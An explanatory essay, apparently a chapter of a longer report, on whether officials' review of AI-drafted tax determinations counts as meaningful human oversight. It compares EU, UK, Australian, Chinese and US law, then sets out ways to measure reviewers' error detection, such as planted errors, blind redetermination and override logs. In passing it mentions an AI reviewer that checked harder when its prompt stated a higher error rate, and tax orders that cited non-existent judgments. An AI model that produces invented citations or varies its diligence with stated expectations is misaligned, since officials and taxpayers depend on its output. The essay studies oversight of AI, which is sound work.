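Suppose software drafts a notice that adds £9,000 of deposits to the caterer's income. The officer reads the draft and the software's summary for two minutes, sees nothing odd and signs. She had the power to change the figure and could have opened the bank statements and the loan agreement, but she did neither. To compare the laws, suppose the same happens to a self-employed caterer in each country, with 9,000 in the local currency.

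### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An extra tax bill has legal effects, so the caterer's protection depends on the word "solely". A company with the same bill could not use Article 22, because the regulation protects only people.

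The EU's data-protection regulators warn in joint guidelines, last revised in 2018, that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. This rejects a literal reading of "solely", under which any signature would take a decision outside the article. Under the guidelines, a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The officer in the example has the authority and presumably the competence, but she considered only a draft and a summary, so her approval probably doesn't count. The guidelines don't bind the courts, though, and they don't specify how many of a taxpayer's 60 pages a reviewer has to open.

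The EU's highest court went further in a case about credit scores. SCHUFA, a German company, uses personal data to predict how likely people are to repay a loan. It supplied a lender with negative information about a woman, and the lender then turned her down. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, it told her the score and outlined the method, but called the details a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

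The court in Wiesbaden that heard her case saw a gap in this. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU (2023) closed the gap by reading "decision" broadly, so that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it was less clear whether a score could be a decision than whether the other conditions applied. It adds that the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of lenders refusing applicants with low scores "in almost all cases".

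Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the ruling as applying even if bank staff were involved, because they nearly always followed the score. On that reading, the officer's two minutes with the file are irrelevant, because the software had already made the decision when it produced the draft.

Courts may not extend the ruling this far. A tax authority both runs the software and issues the notice, so the caterer can put all her questions to one body, and the gap that worried the Wiesbaden court may not arise. "In almost all cases" is also a poor test for a rubber stamp, because even a perfect reviewer approves nearly everything if the software is good. If courts looked only at how often officials follow the software, improving it would make decisions seem more automated, even for officials who check everything.

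If the approval doesn't count as a human decision, the authority needs a legal basis for automated decisions. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024) explains that the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it. The exceptions are explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and a law that authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. Only the last is realistic for tax. Under the SCHUFA judgment, such a law must let people obtain human intervention, give their views and contest the decision. However, Article 23 of the GDPR allows member states to restrict these rights by law for tax purposes.

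Germany has authorised automatic tax assessment, so its tax offices could concede that the officer added nothing and still have a lawful basis for the bill, as long as nothing in the return required an official to handle it. In a country without such a law, the bill's legality may depend on whether the officer really reviewed it. A law that merely lets officials use software may not be enough. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German statute on credit scoring because it regulated how firms use scores, not how they are produced.

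### What Dun & Bradstreet Austria adds

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what people can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit too weak. The judges held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing only a formula is not enough, and even a complex method must be explained. It might be acceptable to explain how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

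The caterer, for example, might learn that her taxable income would be €9,000 lower had the software classed certain deposits as a loan.

But the GDPR guarantees this explanation only for automated decisions. If the authority says an officer made the decision, it can argue that it owes the caterer only the officer's reasons, which tax law usually requires, and no explanation of the software. She could therefore learn less if an officer quickly signs the draft than if the authority admits that nobody reviewed it.

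Convention 108+, a Council of Europe treaty, relies on the taxpayer's right to a hearing. Owens, Stern and colleagues explain in *AI Governance and Taxpayers’ Rights in a Digital Age* that it gives people a right not to be subject to a significant, solely automated decision without having their views taken into consideration. If the software's summary left out the caterer's letter about the loan, a two-minute review of that summary would not meet this standard. As of April 2025, too few countries had ratified the treaty for it to take effect.

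### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a company that builds a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Article 26 adds that organisations using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

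The officer could have opened the loan agreement and rejected the draft. The software might therefore comply with Article 14 even if her approval failed the regulators' test under Article 22. Article 14 sets no minimum time for each file, although a court might decide that an officer with only two minutes lacked the "necessary support".

These duties don't apply to most tax systems anyway. Owens and colleagues cite paragraph 59 of the Act's preamble, under which systems meant for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not be classified as high-risk. That paragraph excludes these systems only from the law-enforcement category, and software that a tax authority uses to investigate crimes could still fall into it. The Act also lists as high-risk software that public authorities use to grant or reclaim essential benefits. This could well include a system like the one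 behind the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, even though a tax authority ran it.

In *Case 5* (Zußner and Wang, 2026), legal scholars from several countries consider an invented taxpayer, Mrs Lupin. Her tax authority demands more tax and a penalty because a data-mining system flagged her, but the authority cannot explain why the system did so. The contributor on EU law, Leonardo Parona, also concludes that the high-risk rules would not apply to her, because the Act exempts the detection of financial fraud. That exemption belongs to the Act's entry on credit scoring, so the preamble's paragraph on tax authorities is the safer basis for his conclusion. Either way, Mrs Lupin would not have the right to an explanation that the Act gives people affected by high-risk systems.

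Even systems that count as high-risk don't have to comply yet. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

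The best-known explanation is in AI guidance that the data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wrote before the Act and put under review when the Act passed. Under this guidance, reviewers should play an active part, not a token one. They need the authority and competence to overrule a recommendation, and they have to weigh it up and consider all the available input data as well as other factors.

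By that standard the officer was not meaningfully involved in the £9,000 decision, because the bank statements were available and she didn't look at them. The time she took matters less than what she checked. For a £100 late-filing penalty, two minutes would have been enough to compare the due date with the original record of receipt, which is all the relevant evidence unless the taxpayer has offered an excuse.

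The consequences of failing the test have become milder. Under the old Article 22, an authority needed one of a few listed grounds to take a solely automated decision. The 2025 Act generally permits such decisions if the organisation tells people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Much stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health information. This could matter for late-filing penalties, because a taxpayer who pleads illness as a reasonable excuse gives HMRC health information.

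So if HMRC admitted that the caterer's notice was automated, the notice could still stand, but she would have a right to ask for a person to be involved. If HMRC maintained that the officer was meaningfully involved, she would have only her ordinary rights to a review and an appeal. Those rights are substantial in Britain, which limits her loss, but the law still gives HMRC a reason to describe an officer's weak check as meaningful involvement.

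Tax law also requires a closure notice to give the officer's own opinion. An officer who adopts the software's conclusion after two minutes has arguably formed an opinion, though not a well-informed one, and a tribunal would struggle to prove that they had not.

### Pintarich and the mental process

An Australian court has ruled on what happens when an official forms no opinion. In December 2014 the ATO wrote to a taxpayer named Pintarich that he could settle his debt by paying $839,115, including interest, by the end of January. He paid on time, but the ATO then told him that he still owed interest. An officer had entered details into a computer template and sent the resulting letter without reading it.

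In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges agreed with the ATO. They held that a decision normally involves someone reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it through an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but nobody had concluded that the ATO should waive the remaining interest, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on. Justice Kerr dissented. He observed that complex decisions made without human mental processes were quickly becoming ordinary, and thought officials should not be able to disown what they had sent out as a decision.

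Here, requiring a mental process kept the tax authority from being bound by its own letter, although such a requirement might seem to protect people from machines. Taxpayers usually learn only what the authority sends them, and under the majority's approach they can't tell from a letter whether anyone made a decision.

The officer in the example would probably pass this test, since she read the draft and agreed with it. If she had signed a batch of 50 notices without opening them, the caterer could argue that nobody had made a decision about her, but this argument would seldom help her against an assessment. Section 175 of the Income Tax Assessment Act 1936 keeps an assessment valid even if the ATO failed to follow the Act in making it, and the High Court confirmed in 2008 that taxpayers must generally dispute the amount through objections and appeals. The court still allowed challenges to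 tentative assessments and to deliberate maladministration, but these exceptions don't cover an officer who signs in haste.

Reform has been slow. The Robodebt royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions in 2023, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change to the Privacy Act will require organisations the Act covers, including government agencies, to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their software makes using personal information. They must also disclose the kinds for which the software does something "substantially and directly related" to making the decision.

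This wording covers the drafted notice whether or not the officer reviewed it properly, so the ATO would gain nothing by exaggerating the officer's role. But a privacy policy describes types of decision, so the caterer won't learn from it that software drafted her bill or that an officer spent two minutes on it.

### Chinese limits on technical evidence

In the Chinese part of Zußner and Wang's study, Wang writes that Chinese law now recognises that an authority cannot base a burdensome decision purely on technology, without human oversight. The main provision, Article 41 of the Administrative Punishment Law (revised in 2021), covers electronic monitoring equipment such as traffic cameras. The authority must review whether a recording is true, clear, complete and accurate, and it may not use an unreviewed or defective recording as evidence for a penalty.

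Wang extends this rule to tax by analogy. If software gathers evidence of possible fraud, an official must verify it before the authority imposes a penalty, and the authority must tell the taxpayer what the evidence is and how it led to the decision. Otherwise the next higher tax authority or a court would have good reason to quash the penalty.

The rule would suit the caterer's case well because it requires completeness, and a summary that omits the loan agreement is incomplete. Spending two minutes on that summary would therefore not meet the standard. The analogy is limited, though, because Article 41 covers penalties, and extra tax on £9,000 is not in itself a punishment. A traffic camera also records an event, whereas the caterer's software interpreted one when it classified the deposits as sales.

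### American rules for high-impact AI

Under US federal policy, adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt an agency from the safeguards for high-impact AI. OMB, the White House budget office, issued the current rules in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. They treat AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision. An agency can still argue that an official's own judgement was the principal basis. That would be hard to argue for the two-minute officer, who had almost no information except the draft.

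The safeguards that the IRS manual requires for such systems come from this memo. An agency must safely stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply.

Agencies can avoid these requirements in two ways. An agency's chief AI officer can waive one, after a written risk assessment, if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. At the IRS, only the Treasury's chief AI officer can grant such a waiver, and must renew it every year. Small, short pilots are also exempt if a senior official certifies them, though the agency should apply the safeguards where practicable. The IRS's AI agent that "builds a case" on suspected fraud is a pilot, so the agency could test it without some of the usual checks, before anyone knows how often it leaves things out.

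The IRS manual holds the officer to a stricter standard. Staff who break its rule on checking the accuracy of AI output risk discipline, up to dismissal. The officer read the summary but did not compare it with anything, so she checked very little. She could lose her job over her approval, but that would not help the caterer, because American courts have long held that the manual gives taxpayers no enforceable rights.

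Since 1998, Congress has required a supervisor to approve most tax penalties personally and in writing, under section 6751(b) of the tax code. Courts have cancelled many penalties because the approval was missing or late. But in *Belair Woods* (2020), the US Tax Court declined to require proof of how thorough the supervisor's review was, so a supervisor who approved the caterer's penalty in two minutes would satisfy the section.

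The section exempts penalties that are "automatically calculated through electronic means". In *Walquist* (2019), the Tax Court applied this exemption to a penalty that a computer program had determined without human involvement. The IRS therefore needs a supervisor's signature if an employee proposed the penalty, but not if a program calculated it without an employee's involvement. It is less clear which rule applies when software drafts a penalty and an employee adopts the draft. An agency short of supervisors would have a reason to leave the employee out of the process.

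### The inspector general's findings

In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), a watchdog for the IRS, reported on how far the agency had followed OMB's memo. It examined five high-impact uses of AI that help select cases. According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026), two of them had no documented impact assessment, and the IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than the memo. Four of the five had no records of how staff had tested the data.

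Program managers and data scientists told TIGTA that their teams had checked the data and found it fit for use. According to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, TIGTA wrote that the responsible officials "did not prioritize documenting or standardizing" these checks. TIGTA warned that without written procedures the software's output could be inaccurate or biased, but it did not report that officers had acted on wrong output.

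The gaps still matter for review because an impact assessment has to cover the quality of the data and the system's potential effects, and an officer's managers would learn from it what kinds of mistakes to expect. All five uses draw on the same data warehouse, and TIGTA also reported that the warehouse's internal web page advises staff not to rely on its data in place of the source systems for operational decisions. An officer who checked a flag against the warehouse might be comparing the software's input with itself.

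Agencies had until April 2026 to meet OMB's requirements. The IRS agreed to complete the missing assessments by November 2026, and neither account mentions it suspending any of the five systems in the meantime. IRS managers said they still had no implementation guidance from the Treasury in July. The agency adopted standard procedures for checking data that month, before the report came out.

A watchdog can therefore find that an agency has missed a deadline, but the memo lets the agency decide what stopping "safely" involves. A taxpayer whom one of these systems selected for audit would struggle to use the missing assessment in court, because judges usually consider whether she owes the tax, not why the IRS picked her.

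### Whether a court has struck down nominal review

It is unclear whether any court has struck down a tax determination solely because an official's review was nominal. The closest rulings mostly rest on other grounds. Indian courts have set aside orders that cited non-existent judgments. Those citations strongly suggest that nobody checked the orders, but the defect was the citations themselves, so an order without errors would have survived even if an official had signed it just as quickly.

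In *Scar v Commissioner* (1987), an American case from before modern AI, the IRS had sent a couple a tax demand based on a tax shelter they had no connection to. The IRS admitted in the notice that their return was unavailable and that it had therefore applied the top rate of tax. A federal appeals court held the notice invalid. It reasoned that the law requires the IRS to "determine" that someone owes more tax, and that the IRS could not have done so without considering information about that particular taxpayer.

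Later courts have mostly applied *Scar* only to notices that show on their face that nobody made a determination. The caterer's notice would list her own deposits with dates and amounts, so it would look carefully prepared. When software writes specific reasons, a notice is less likely to show how little anyone checked it.

In a 2023 case outside tax, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. The court could find this because it expected Uber to show what its reviewers had contributed. A taxpayer who had to prove that an officer had contributed nothing would have far less chance of succeeding, because the tax authority holds the evidence.

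*Case 5* mostly predicts that Mrs Lupin would win, but seldom because of how an official reviewed her file. Parona thinks an EU court would quash a notice issued without human involvement. He expects it to quash a notice that someone had overseen too, because the authority could not give reasons. In Germany, the tax court would investigate the facts, refuse to accept the algorithm's flag as a justification, and set the right amount of tax itself. Austria's Federal Finance Court would also decide the case afresh and could not adopt the software's result without examining it. In France, the authority would have to prove that the penalty was justified, but Mrs Lupin could not see the source code because the law protects methods of investigating offences.

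Italy is a partial exception. Its highest administrative court requires a human contribution capable of checking, confirming or rejecting an automated decision. The two-minute officer could have done all three, so whether her review would meet this requirement depends on whether judges consider her ability to check the decision or the checking she actually did.

These are predictions about an invented case, but they suggest why judgments on nominal review may be hard to find. If a court works out the tax itself, it doesn't need to decide whether two minutes of review were enough. The caterer wins if the £9,000 was a loan and loses if it came from undeclared sales, regardless of how carefully the officer worked. The court's own calculation protects only taxpayers who reach a court with their documents.

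A taxpayer who wanted to prove that nobody had really reviewed her case would need to know how long the officer had the file open and which documents the officer looked at. The IRS manual requires AI systems to keep an audit trail of all access to taxpayers' information, so the IRS should have some of this evidence. But it has to keep the instructions that staff give the software for only one year, and a tax dispute can easily last longer.

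## How to test whether review is real and what improves it

Access logs can show that an officer never opened the bank statements, but an officer who did open them may still have missed the error. An authority can measure how often officers catch errors only if it establishes which drafts were wrong.

### What an override rate hides

Suppose software drafts 10,000 determinations, of which 200 are wrong, and officers override 100 drafts. Of these overrides, 60 correct an error and 40 replace a correct figure with a wrong one. The officers have found 60 of the 200 errors, a detection rate of 30%. They missed the other 140 and added 40 of their own, so review reduced the number of wrong determinations by only 10%, from 200 to 180.

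The override rate in this example is 1%, but very good and very bad reviewers can have the same rate:

| Overrides that correct an error | Overrides that create an error | Detection rate | Errors left (200 without review) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 60 | 40 | 30% | 180 |
| 50 | 50 | 25% | 200 |
| 20 | 80 | 10% | 260 |

Review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. The size of the errors matters too. If the 60 corrections were worth £50 each and the 40 new errors £900 each, the officers would have corrected £3,000 of errors and introduced £36,000 of new ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, defines effective oversight as reducing how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and counts the risks that people introduce by intervening.

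Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes advice from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show they have genuinely assessed its output. Frequent agreement alone would be a poor reason to flag someone, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight either.

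A single detection rate for a whole office can also mix real review with nominal review. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who weighs up the successful candidate's profile but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. A tax office might examine large refunds closely but sign small extra bills unread. It should therefore measure separately how often reviewers catch drafts that charge too much and drafts that charge too little.

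### Planting known errors

The most direct test is to deliberately put errors in front of officers. An experienced colleague takes drafts she has verified, alters some of them (for example, by counting a £9,000 loan as sales) and mixes them into the officers' ordinary work. If an officer approves an altered draft, she stops it before it reaches a taxpayer. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit guidance, lists a similar option, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

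If officers find 30 of 100 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 40%. The authority can conclude that its officers miss most errors of this kind, but it can't tell whether they are better or worse than officers in another office who found 35. It would need to plant around 320 errors to narrow the interval to about five percentage points either side.

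The test also needs drafts without errors, because an officer who rejects every draft would catch every error. A benchmark for AI reviewers in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) consists of 100 errors inserted into ten psychology papers, but does not measure false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a design that does, with 45 altered and 15 clean copies of papers in each of two fields.

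Clean copies also make it possible to detect rubber-stamping. If officers approve 97% of the clean drafts and 95% of the altered ones, their approval hardly depends on what the draft contains.

In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and experts on teaching checked the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. An officer with the same rates who checked 1,000 drafts, 30 of them wrong, would find about 13 errors and query 97 correct drafts. The experts caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, so an authority could make its officers look good by planting large errors.

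Whether reviewers catch an error depends even more on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The workers caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the task's rules to recognise.

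With these detection rates, a test with 80 digit errors and 20 rule errors would give an overall rate of 72%, while a test with 20 digit errors and 80 rule errors would give 41%. A tax authority should therefore publish a separate detection rate for each kind of error, including omitted facts. Its tests should also include errors the software has actually made, since people may not think of the strangest ones.

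Too many planted errors would spoil the test, because reviewers look harder when they expect to find something. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports this for an AI reviewer, which checked more when its prompt gave a higher error rate. Altering 100 correct drafts among the 10,000 in the first example would raise the error rate from 2% to 3%, which officers might not notice. But if the authority put all 100 into a separate batch of 300 drafts, it would learn how officers perform when a third of the drafts are wrong, rather than how they perform in their normal work.

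### Redoing a random sample

Planted errors measure only how well officers find the kinds of errors someone thought to plant. To learn how well they find other kinds, the authority can give the complete file to another officer, who decides the case without seeing the software's answer or the first officer's. Nathwani proposes such blind decisions for testing a new model, but they can also test the officers who review its determinations.

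Finding errors by blind redetermination takes a lot of officer time because most determinations are right. At an error rate of 2%, the authority would have to redo 5,000 files to find 100 of the software's errors. At 45 minutes a file, that would take one officer nearly two and a half years.

It can save most of this time by sampling overrides and approvals separately. Suppose it redoes all 100 overrides and finds that 60 were right, then redoes a random 1,000 of the 9,900 approvals and finds 14 errors. That rate suggests that officers missed about 139 errors across all the approvals, so the estimated detection rate is 60 out of 199, or 30%. The 95% interval is about 21% to 42%, almost as narrow as with 100 planted errors. The exercise takes 825 hours and counts errors the software actually made instead of planted ones.

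The second officer makes mistakes too. If she decides 3% of cases wrongly and the software only 2%, then in 1,000 files she will disagree with about 29 correct drafts and 20 wrong ones, so most of the disagreements will come from her errors. The authority should have a third person settle each disagreement with all the documents available, rather than treat the second officer's answer as correct.

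For discretionary decisions, the test also requires measuring how much officers differ. If two officers working alone typically set penalty reductions 10 percentage points apart, a draft that is 8 points away from one officer's figure isn't clearly wrong.

### Comparing overrides with objections

The easiest of the three measurements uses records the tax authority may already have. In its audit guidance, the ICO tells organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. A tax authority can match this log with later objections to see how often taxpayers successfully challenge approved drafts and how often they successfully challenge overrides.

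But this comparison misses many errors. If 30 of the 40 wrong overrides in the first example reduced somebody's bill, those 30 people won't object. At most 10 wrong overrides can then show up, so the officers' judgement looks better than it is. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may also stay silent because they don't know the procedure or fear being disadvantaged. An authority that receives few objections therefore can't conclude that its officers are catching the errors.

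### Designs that might improve review

Most experiments on review have been done outside tax, and some used people with little reason to care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. The evidence for the bias was much weaker in the studies that found it among experts doing a real task from their job. Tax officers may therefore do better than online workers, although officers in a laboratory don't have a queue of other files waiting.

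**Judging before seeing the output.** An officer could write down her own view of the £9,000 before the software shows her its draft. Green cites studies in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved how they worked with an algorithm. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) applies the idea to research by having people make key choices before they can see the results. The study did not observe how long they spent on each choice or what they looked at.

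In *EduPanel*, experts revised their own rating 21% of the time when the AI's rating was wrong, and only 17% of those revisions were misdirected. But they revised just 17% of the time when the AI was right, so people who have made up their minds may also ignore good advice.

Having reviewers judge every case before they see the software's answer would use up most of the time the software saves. An authority could instead require this for a random tenth of files and use those decisions to measure the software's errors.

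**Showing source documents beside the summary.** In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the original table was on the screen throughout. Participants caught wrong digits and wrong cells at high rates, which shows that people can catch many errors when the evidence is in front of them. But everyone had the table, so the experiment doesn't show how much it helped. The source was also a single table, whereas an officer with 60 pages beside her summary still has to find the right page.

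Access to the source also doesn't help much if the reviewer doesn't understand the rule. Only 21% of workers correctly handled a figure that was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two ways of measuring emissions. Similarly, an officer could find the loan agreement and still misjudge how the law treats a partly forgiven loan.

**Requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement.** Beck and colleagues tested the opposite arrangement, in which disagreement takes more work. Half of the workers had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's figure. These workers made fewer corrections and missed more of the AI's errors, but they wrongly changed fewer correct figures. They were 68% accurate, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors.

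Requiring extra work to override the software changed which mistakes people made more than how many they made. This is a weak argument for requiring equal paperwork for accepting and overriding if an authority cares only about total errors, but a stronger one if it especially wants to keep the software's errors from reaching taxpayers.

Requiring officers to explain each agreement takes a lot of time because they agree so often. At two minutes each, explaining the 9,900 approvals in the first example would take 330 hours, and officers could soon be pasting in the same sentence. A reference to the page that supports the largest disputed figure would be harder to fake, and a colleague could check it quickly.

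**Setting time budgets.** The ICO expects reviewers to have a manageable caseload, but a minimum time per file is a poor substitute for that. Workers in Beck and colleagues' study spent about as long on screens with errors (54 seconds) as on screens without them (55 seconds). They also spent equally long on the answers they got right and the answers they got wrong. When the analysis controlled for other factors, workers who took longest over the whole task missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. The study did not assign time at random, so these workers may have been slower because they were more careful.

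They did assign a bonus at random, offering £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of workers, but it had no clear effect. The bonus may have been too small, or people may already have been trying, in which case better evidence or training would help them more than pressure to try harder. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers with cases known to be wrong. Planted errors could serve this purpose if officers learned afterwards which ones they had missed.

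Even a brief review can be useful if the reviewer knows where to look. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer that was allowed to look up one line of a draft's sources found about a third of the planted errors. It chose the right line 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. It is not known whether tax officers choose as well, but a tax authority could find out by letting them open only one document per file.

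A second reviewer helps most if she works from the documents rather than a summary and doesn't know what the first decided, though this is also the most expensive arrangement. If two officers each find 30% of errors and their mistakes are independent, together they find 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). But if both read the same summary and it leaves out a loan, the second may add nothing. She may also check less carefully if she knows a colleague has already signed.

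Sending her only the overrides would take much less work. In the first example, she would have 100 files to check and could remove up to 40 new errors. But if officers had to defend every override to a colleague and none of their approvals, they would have another reason to approve the AI's determinations.

### Sending only doubtful cases to officers

Authorities could save more time by letting software handle the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to officers. This assumes that officers will decide those cases as well as they would have without software, which may not be true.

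Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption on 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians read case descriptions based on real patients and chose treatments for up to three causes. They first worked alone. The researchers then showed some of them all of the AI's predictions, while for others the AI withheld those likely to do harm and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. These are the results for the predictions likely to do harm, about 89% of which were wrong:

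| | Clinician alone | AI prediction shown | AI prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding bad predictions stopped clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments, but they still missed more needed treatments than when they worked alone. They did so even though they had to confirm beforehand that a withheld prediction didn't mean the patient was free of the condition. The rise in missed treatments was concentrated among clinicians who had never used such a tool, so experience may help, but the study was too small to establish this.

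Software that reports on a caterer's wages and expenses but leaves her cash account for the officer to check could have a similar effect. The officer may assume the account is fine because the report doesn't mention it.

The software also has to recognise which cases are doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. On 10,000 files, this would be a difference of 960 reviews, which a tax authority could miss if it chose software on accuracy alone.

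Some errors will be in files that the software is confident about. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated payment reviews in an American food-benefit programme, comparing review of only AI-flagged cases with a combination of flags and ordinary review. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with flags alone and 25 with the combination. When it flagged all of them, the numbers rose to 21 and 27.

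In this simulation, using flags alone did worse, even with perfect flagging, than combining poor flagging with ordinary review, because some types of error never produce a flag. The result depends on the study's assumptions, including an 80% chance that a reviewer corrects a flagged error, but it still supports keeping some ordinary review of unflagged files. Germany's tax offices do this by drawing cases at random.

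### Proposals for who should do the testing

Green wants governments to presume that human oversight doesn't work until an agency shows that it does. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, considering how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It would then test how people use the algorithm, starting with laypeople and moving on to the officials who would do the job. It could adopt the algorithm only if the tests suggested that decisions would improve and if the public or an elected body approved. It would then have to keep monitoring its use.

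Green would rely mainly or entirely on the algorithm when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. He warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. For a late-filing penalty, his view is therefore close to that of people who support automatic assessment.

The main objection to Green's proposal is that it puts the burden of proof on the new system. The officials in Dakar valued property much less accurately than a formula did, but under this proposal the government could keep using their valuations without testing them until the formula was approved. Green's procedure doesn't force an agency to improve the status quo, though he says that rejecting an algorithm needn't mean keeping it. One remedy would be to test officials' unaided decisions in the same experiment. Tax authorities would also object to publishing how they select cases, though they could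 publish detection rates without revealing their filters.

Guglyuvatyy (2025), in *Balancing innovation and integrity*, proposes that a second AI system independently oversee automated tax determinations. It would cross-check their data, logic and legal interpretation, look for bias, and explain the results to taxpayers. Officers would keep the final decision. He argues that continuous checking of this kind is often too complex or too large a job for people, but accepts that the second system could also make mistakes.

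A second AI system could find errors that an officer has no time to look for. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* reports that different language models catch surprisingly different errors, so a second model from another company may be more useful than a second run of the first. But according to the paper, having models judge each other's output can't show whether there are kinds of error they all miss, which is one reason it used planted errors instead. No model can find a document, such as a loan agreement, that nobody put on the file. An officer still has to judge the second system's warnings, and if she has no more time than before, she may end up approving two systems' outputs instead of one. The tax authority would also need to test the second system with planted errors.

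Nezhad Nisi and colleagues, at Leiden University and King's College London, recommend that tax authorities have a person give a second opinion when a taxpayer contests an automated decision, or when the decision would previously have required an official's evaluative judgement. They also say that authorities should test their AI periodically, and that an official who uses AI to support a decision against a taxpayer should fully understand the reasons for that decision and be able to explain them.

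They propose guidelines rather than legal rules, partly because some of the demands are hard to turn into enforceable duties and partly because the technology is still changing. But an authority can adopt the guidelines and still ignore a bad test result. The testing guideline is about the AI's functionality, effectiveness and outcomes, so an authority could also follow it without measuring whether its officers catch errors. A required detection rate would be easier to enforce, but somebody would have to decide what rate is good enough for each kind of determination.

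### Results that would favour each view

A tax authority could test the three views together by randomly dividing similar draft determinations into three groups. Officers would leave the first group unreviewed, review the second under normal conditions, and review the third with the original documents and more time. A panel that didn't know which group each draft was in would later establish which determinations were right, and the authority would correct any errors the panel found.

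If the second group had far fewer errors than the first, including fewer overcharges, that would support the view that review as authorities now practise it protects taxpayers. If only the third group improved, supporters could still say that people can check the machine, but sceptics would be right that officers working under normal conditions mostly just sign the drafts. The sceptics' case would be strongest if the third group did no better than the first, especially if officers in a separate test approved clean and altered drafts at nearly the same rate.

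Automatic assessment is justified only if the unreviewed group has few errors, officers' overrides create about as many errors as they correct, and most overcharged taxpayers object in time. To measure how many object, the panel would have to wait until the deadline for objections had passed before correcting anything. If 20 taxpayers in the unreviewed group were overcharged and only 4 objected, the authority could not rely on objections to replace officers' review, however accurate its software was on average.

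The authority should run the trial separately for late-filing penalties, income-tax bills and penalties for carelessness, because a different view could be right for each.
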